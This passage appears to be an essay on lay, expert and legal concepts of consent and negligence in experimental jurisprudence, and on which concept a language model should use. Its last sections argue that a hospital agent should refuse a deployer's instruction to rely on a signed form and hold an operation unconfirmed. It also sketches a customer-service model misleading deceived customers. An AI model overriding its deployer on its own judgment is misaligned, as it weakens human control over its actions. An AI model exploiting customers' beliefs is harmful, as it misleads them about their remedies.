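The most developed argument for doing so concerns criminal law. Robinson and Darley, in *The Utility of Desert* (1997), argue that criminal law controls crime partly through its moral credibility, which it loses when its verdicts and punishments seem unjust to the community. *Empirical Desert* describes one way this could work. People who are unsure whether something is wrong may defer to the law's moral authority. For example, a trader who doubts that a new kind of deal is harmful may accept the law's judgment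 that it is wrong because the law has usually been right about theft and assault.

This only works if the community largely agrees about what is just. Robinson and Darley (2007), in *Intuitions of Justice*, report that people's judgments about serious wrongdoing are mostly intuitive, but nuanced and widely shared. Robinson and Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, find agreement across demographic groups and cultures about physical aggression, taking things without consent, and deception in transactions. But people who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about how to describe it. Sommers's participants condemned people who lied to get someone's agreement, but were divided over whether the person deceived had consented.

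Following the public would sometimes make the law more lenient. In one study in *The Disutility of Injustice*, popular crime-control doctrines imposed more punishment than people thought offenders deserved. Two other studies suggested that such departures from shared ideas of justice make people less willing to cooperate with the law and obey it. Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein reported seven sets of studies that they think undermine these claims, and the two sides still disagree about how to interpret the results. *How to improve empirical desert* (2009) objects that advocates of following the public have picked some moral intuitions and ignored others. These advocates also have not shown how much weight the gain in compliance should have against other consequences.

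Robinson and Darley's argument about compliance, even if right, is about verdicts and sentences rather than the meanings of words. Many Americans think recklessness is enough to justify punishment where the law requires knowledge. A legislature that wanted to follow them could make recklessness sufficient for the crime without changing what "knowingly" means.

Other arguments for lay concepts are more directly about meaning. Arbel points out that the law can guide people only if they understand it, and that the public can act as a check on the legal system only if it knows the rules. Fair notice is a related concern, since someone who faces prison under a statute written in everyday words should have been able to tell what it prohibited.

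These arguments are stronger for some laws than for others. Anya Bernstein, whom Arbel cites, notes that the audience for legal language is often a government agency rather than a citizen. An elected legislature may also have chosen a technical definition, and a survey of a few hundred people lacks comparable democratic authority to replace it.

### Who has authority over a legal concept?

Felipe Jiménez argues in *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* that law is an artificial system of governance, and that public understanding does not determine what legal concepts mean. Similarly, whether a football player is offside depends on the rules and how referees apply them, even if most spectators misunderstand the rule. But he makes an exception for concepts such as reasonableness, which he thinks "invite or require" some use of lay understandings. He therefore has less reason to object to surveys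 about reasonable care than to surveys about proximate cause.

Lewis replies that judges can be skilled at applying a concept without having the final authority over what it should be, since precedent can entrench a mistake. He argues that courts in England and Wales have confused having the mental capacity to make a decision with being autonomous, and so can deny vulnerable adults' claims to autonomy on mistaken grounds. Lay people did better on this point in Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's experiments, where they distinguished autonomy from consent.

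Some legal questions also depend on concepts that lawyers have no special expertise in. Suppose a woman signs a document refusing life-sustaining treatment, then develops dementia and begs for it. Whether the refusal should still bind her doctors may depend partly on whether she is, in the relevant sense, the same person as the woman who signed. Lewis sees no reason to give lawyers' intuitions about personal identity much more weight than anyone else's.

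But lay judgments can be unfair to people the public dislikes. Lewis describes a study in which a man takes part in research and then has an accident that changes his moral character. Participants tended to think he could have his research data destroyed if he had become a better person, but not if he had become a worse one. Vilius Dranseika and colleagues repeated the study in several countries and included lawyers, who were more likely to uphold his right even when he had become worse. A right to withdraw from research gives people little protection if it depends on whether others like them. Arbel also accepts that courts must often resist majority opinion to protect equality, constitutional limits and minorities.

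According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a view between these positions is common in the field. It holds that agreement with an ordinary concept gives the law at most a defeasible reason to use that concept, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. Tobia's work fits this view, since he writes that experiments do not simply compute answers to legal questions.

How strong a reason the law has to match ordinary usage should depend on what it gains by doing so. The reason is strong when a criminal statute uses an everyday word without defining it, because people need fair notice of what the statute prohibits. It is much weaker when the legislature has defined the word and the ordinary concept includes something that looks like prejudice. Sommers, writing on consent, and Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, writing on intent, study lay concepts closely but oppose simply adopting them.

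Lewis adds that choosing between competing concepts requires deciding what the concept is for. A lie about the cost of surgery should matter a great deal if the purpose of consent is to let people live by their own priorities, but less if its purpose is only to separate surgery from assault. Experiments cannot show which purpose to choose, but once lawmakers have chosen one, researchers can use experiments to test whether jurors and doctors would apply a revised definition in a way that serves it.

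### Following the law

These arguments are about courts, which decide people's rights. A language model more often explains, predicts or drafts something, though it may also act on someone's behalf. Robinson and Darley's evidence is about obedience to the state, so it does not show that people would trust a model more, or cooperate with it more, if it shared their concepts.

One option is for models to follow legal doctrine. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods. It presents law as a resource both for specifying how a system should behave and for getting it to behave that way.

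The main attraction of using legal definitions is their legitimacy. If a developer writes its own definition of consent, millions of users may be subject to a definition they had no part in choosing. Courts and legislatures have at least worked out many of their definitions in public, and in a democracy citizens can vote for people who will change them. The law also has methods for deciding unclear cases, such as comparing them with earlier decisions.

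A model has users in many jurisdictions with conflicting laws. Even within the United States, federal appeals courts disagree about when police deception invalidates consent to a search. A model could follow the law where the user lives, but it may not know where that is, and the other party to a transaction may live somewhere else. Following the strictest rule would not always work, because one country may require a disclosure that another forbids.

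The law also permits many things that are wrong. In most American states, obtaining sex by deception is not rape, but the deceived person may still have a moral complaint. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* is compatible with this point, since it presents legal alignment as a complement to other approaches rather than a replacement. The proposal is more convincing as a way to limit what a model does and to reason about disputes than as a complete account of what moral words mean.

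### Following the public

Models could instead match lay judgment, which suits conversation better. Someone who asks whether a friend "caused" an argument means the word in its ordinary sense, and an answer based on the but-for test would be strange. A model that used such words in a technical sense without saying so would mislead people even if its answers were legally correct.

Arbel also argues that ordinary people know things officials and scholars don't, because they learn from everyday dealings with landlords, doctors and shops. Combining many people's judgments can also cancel out individual mistakes. He cites a forecasting competition with about 3,300 participants, where the average participant did slightly worse than chance but the combined forecast ranked at the 95th percentile. The competition supports using lay people's knowledge of facts more than their moral judgments, because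 no later event will show whether the majority was right about consent, as later events did for the forecasts.

It is also unclear which public's concepts a model should match. Chinese and American students in Justin Levinson's research attributed different states of mind to the same defendants. Within the United States, a substantial minority of Sommers's participants rejected the majority's view of consent. Robinson and Kurzban found agreement about the most basic wrongs, but that agreement does not settle these disagreements or determine how long the government can reasonably detain an immigrant.

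Arbel warns that models tend to reproduce majority views and can leave out marginalized groups. He recommends asking models to answer as members of minority groups and checking for large differences between the groups' answers. He also recommends consulting real communities, because simulated answers become less reliable as the group becomes more specific. These checks could reveal a disagreement, but a developer would still have to decide what the model should do about it.

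If many people learn what "reasonable" means from the same few models, those models could change the usage they are supposed to reflect. A convenient source can influence even professionals. In an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers added Wikipedia articles about a random sample of Irish legal decisions, and judges then cited those decisions more than comparable ones without articles. Nobody has shown that models have a similar effect on the meaning of legal words, but the possibility is a reason not to treat future surveys of ordinary usage as an independent check on models.

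### Following the experts

Matching expert judgment differs from matching doctrine because experts must apply rules to cases the rules do not clearly cover. Experts may also know which details to ignore. In Tobia's study of intent, severity barely affected the answers of law students and judges. A developer could ask lawyers to grade a model's answers to legal questions and philosophers to grade its answers to moral ones.

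The experts might still disagree about who should do the grading. Critics of lay surveys have proposed relying on legal philosophers, practising lawyers or legal officials. Jiménez suggests limiting the group to officials, but Tobia notes that this would also exclude the intuitions of most legal philosophers, who are not officials. No official body has the authority to decide moral questions.

Experts can also share a bias. Most of the French judges surveyed about the indifferent chairman showed the same side-effect effect as lay people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Lee Epstein and colleagues of 4,644 votes by Supreme Court justices in 530 free-speech cases. Both liberal and conservative justices supported free speech more when the case aligned with their political values. A model trained to match the justices could learn that pattern along with their legal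 skill.

Expert judgment is therefore most useful where there is an independent way to check it. If a lawyer says that a state gives patients two years to sue, a model can check the statute. It can also examine a philosopher's reasons for saying that deception always invalidates consent, but no comparable text settles that question.

### Following the public without its mistakes

A fourth option is to keep the ordinary concept but correct the errors people make in applying it. For example, people judge a farmer to be more negligent if a flood occurs, but most disregard the flood when they compare her with a farmer who had a dry year. A model could use the judgment people make after comparing the two farmers.

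The difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Lewis sets out the usual argument in two steps:

1. An experiment shows that a certain factor influences people's judgments.
2. Judgments influenced by that factor are unreliable for the purpose at hand.

If both premises are true, the judgments deserve less weight. But the experiment supports only the first, and the second needs a moral or legal argument.

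Lewis illustrates this with a study of how people interpret treaties. Benedikt Pirker and Izabela Skoczeń found that when a statement about a treaty had moral content, such as a duty not to commit genocide, lay people rated an interpretation as true even if it had no basis in the treaty's rule. A lawyer who thinks interpretation should be morally neutral will regard this as a mistake, but someone who thinks law necessarily includes moral principles may not.

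A developer would face the same problem. Side-by-side comparison supports removing the effect of outcomes from judgments of negligence, but only about half of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants thought the two farmers deserved the same punishment. A developer who also removed it from judgments of punishment would be replacing the public's view of punishment with its own. Even when a judgment passes every test for bias, Lewis gives it only some weight, because it may conflict with other good reasons.

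This is the best of the four standards for questions about ordinary morality, provided the developer publishes its reasons for each correction. Otherwise, users could not tell whether the model was correcting people's mistakes or just disagreeing with them. It is a poor standard for questions about what the law is, because a mistaken rule remains the law until someone with authority changes it.

### Arbel's three kinds of legal test

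Arbel divides legal tests of reasonableness into descriptive, normative and hybrid ones, according to how much depends on what ordinary people think.

| Kind of test | Examples | How a court could use evidence of lay judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, or what a statute's words ordinarily mean | As direct evidence on the legal question |
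| Normative | The Hand formula, or constitutional limits on police searches | To make clear when a ruling departs from what people think |
| Hybrid | Negligence, consent and the interpretation of contracts | As evidence for the factual part, leaving the value judgment to the court |

The descriptive tests are the easiest to apply with a survey. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested at a 2020 Supreme Court hearing that the most useful way to find a statute's ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. But even these tests require choosing whom to ask. In debt-collection cases, some courts use the "reasonable consumer" and others the "least sophisticated consumer", who is easier to mislead.

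The boundaries between these classes are also unclear. Arbel classifies negligence as hybrid but the Hand formula, a test of negligence, as normative. Güver and Kneer note how much American states' jury instructions vary in their explanations of the reasonable person. A test could therefore be closer to one class in one state and to a different class in another.

Arbel designed the division for people who advise or judge, and he thinks models should assist human decision-makers rather than replace them. The division also works well for a model's own conduct when the question is how other people will understand something. If most shoppers would misunderstand the label "made from natural fruit" on a juice with artificial flavours, a model should not write it, even if a court would allow it.

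The hybrid class carries over less well to agents that act on their own. When a court uses a model, a judge makes the value judgment. An agent acting alone has nobody to make it at the moment of decision, so its developer or the organization using it must have made it in advance. A court also has to reach a verdict about something that has already happened, while an agent can often ask another question, wait or do nothing.

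Normative tests are risky for the same reason. Tobia imagines a company that sells yachts and gives its profits to charity. Each sale saves five lives, but pollution from making the yacht kills one person nearby. The company could cheaply eliminate the pollution, but its donations would then save only two lives per sale. Continuing to pollute therefore saves a net four lives per sale rather than two. Many people would still say that the company had not taken reasonable care, though Tobia accepts that some readers may disagree.

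An agent that ran the company and tried only to maximize welfare would keep polluting. If a court made the same choice, the townspeople could argue their case and appeal, but the agent's decision could kill someone before anyone reviewed it. That is a reason to give agents firm limits on harming people without their agreement, even if a judge may sometimes weigh such harms against benefits.

Arbel's advice about openness does apply to models. If a judge rules that "no reasonable person" could have understood an advertisement as an offer, but is really making a policy choice, Arbel wants her to say so. A model that departs from ordinary usage should be equally open. It could tell a user that most people would call something consent, then give its reasons for disagreeing.

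### Choosing a concept by task

If each standard suits only some questions, a model could learn several concepts and use the one that fits the task. Lawyers already do something like this. In Tobia's experiment, both judges and law students were less willing to call an act intentional in a legal context.

A model may not switch as reliably. In Bessis and colleagues' study of Polish criminal cases, telling models to use legal expertise had only small and inconsistent effects on their ratings of guilt. The study did not test individual concepts, but it suggests that telling a model to "answer as a lawyer" may not be enough.

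Users also often don't say whether they mean the legal or the moral concept. Someone who writes "Was I negligent?" after a car accident might be worried about a lawsuit or feel guilty. A model can ask which question she means, or answer both separately. It should not answer the moral question as if it were the legal one, because she may then think that a successful defence in court means she did nothing wrong.

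A more serious danger is choosing whichever concept is most convenient. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that people who sign a contract because of a lie often feel bound by it. A company's customer-service model could exploit this by telling a deceived customer, "You agreed to the terms." The statement may be true in the ordinary sense, but the customer would probably infer that she had no legal remedy. *How to improve empirical desert* raises a similar concern that criminal-law policymakers may exploit lay people by relying on lay beliefs that the policymakers themselves consider mistaken.

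Choosing a concept by task therefore needs limits. The model should make clear which sense of a word it is using when the difference matters to the user's decision. It should also choose the concept that fits the question, regardless of which answer benefits the company that deployed it.

### Did the deceived patient consent?

In Sommers's ankle-surgery story, a doctor lies to Marvin about his insurance. If Marvin asked a language model whether he had consented, the answer would depend on which of the four standards the model followed.

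| Standard | Did Marvin consent to the operation? |
|---|---|
| American tort doctrine | Probably, under the Restatement's test, but some judges and textbook writers state a stricter rule |
| Lay judgment | Yes, according to about two thirds of participants |
| Expert moral judgment | No, according to most philosophers and bioethicists |
| Corrected lay judgment | Unclear, because it depends on whether overlooking what mattered to Marvin is an error |

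**As a legal adviser**, the model should use legal doctrine and first ask where the operation took place. In the United States, it should treat the touching and the bill as separate issues. A battery claim could be difficult because the lie was not about the essential character of the operation, which is what matters under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. But Marvin may have grounds to challenge the bill, since fraud can make a contract voidable.

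A useful answer would be, "You may have consented to the surgery in the legal sense, but that doesn't mean you have to pay for it." The model should then ask what Marvin signed and whether he has any record of the doctor's statement. It should also warn him that claims have a time limit and suggest he speak to a local lawyer. A bare "yes" would be harmful because people in his position already tend to give up too easily.

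**As a predictor of a jury**, the model should estimate what jurors will think, even if its own answer would differ. Of Sommers's participants, 66% leaned towards seeing consent. If 12 jurors resembled those participants and judged independently, the chance that all 12 would lean that way before deliberating would be 0.66¹², or about 0.7%. Most juries would start divided, so the model should not confidently predict that "the jury will find consent".

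The judge's instructions could also change the result. In Sommers's similar story about Sophia's bunion, after reading a definition of battery, 60% of participants voted that the lying surgeon had committed it. Only about 50 people read that version, so the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. The model should therefore ask what question the jury will have to answer. It should also rely on surveys rather than its own judgment, since the models in Arbel's revised study found much less consent than people did after a lie about loyalty points.

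The model needs a stricter standard **when it acts as an agent that must itself obtain consent**. Suppose a hospital uses it to book operations and collect patients' authorizations, and before Marvin's surgery it discovers that his insurance will not pay. Most lay people might still say that he had consented, and a court might not call the operation battery. But the model knows that Marvin would refuse if he had to pay, and it can correct his mistake with one message, so it should tell him the cost and ask again.

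The agent cannot justify staying silent by appealing to lay morality, since Sommers's participants condemned the deception even when they judged that there was consent. The philosophers' view is also easier to defend before an operation than after it, because deciding afterwards that Marvin did not consent could make the doctor liable for battery. Before the operation, the same decision only requires the agent to give him accurate information and let him choose.

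The agent should make sure Marvin understands what the operation is, is capable of deciding and has a real chance to refuse, as the lay concept seems to require. It should also tell him anything the law requires and any other fact it has good reason to think would change his mind. It need not explain every detail of the hospital's billing system, since too much trivial information could hide the one fact he cares about.

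If the hospital tells the agent to rely on a consent form that Marvin signed before anyone discovered the mistake, the agent should not treat the form as permission to proceed. It should leave the operation unconfirmed until someone has told Marvin what he will have to pay and he has agreed.
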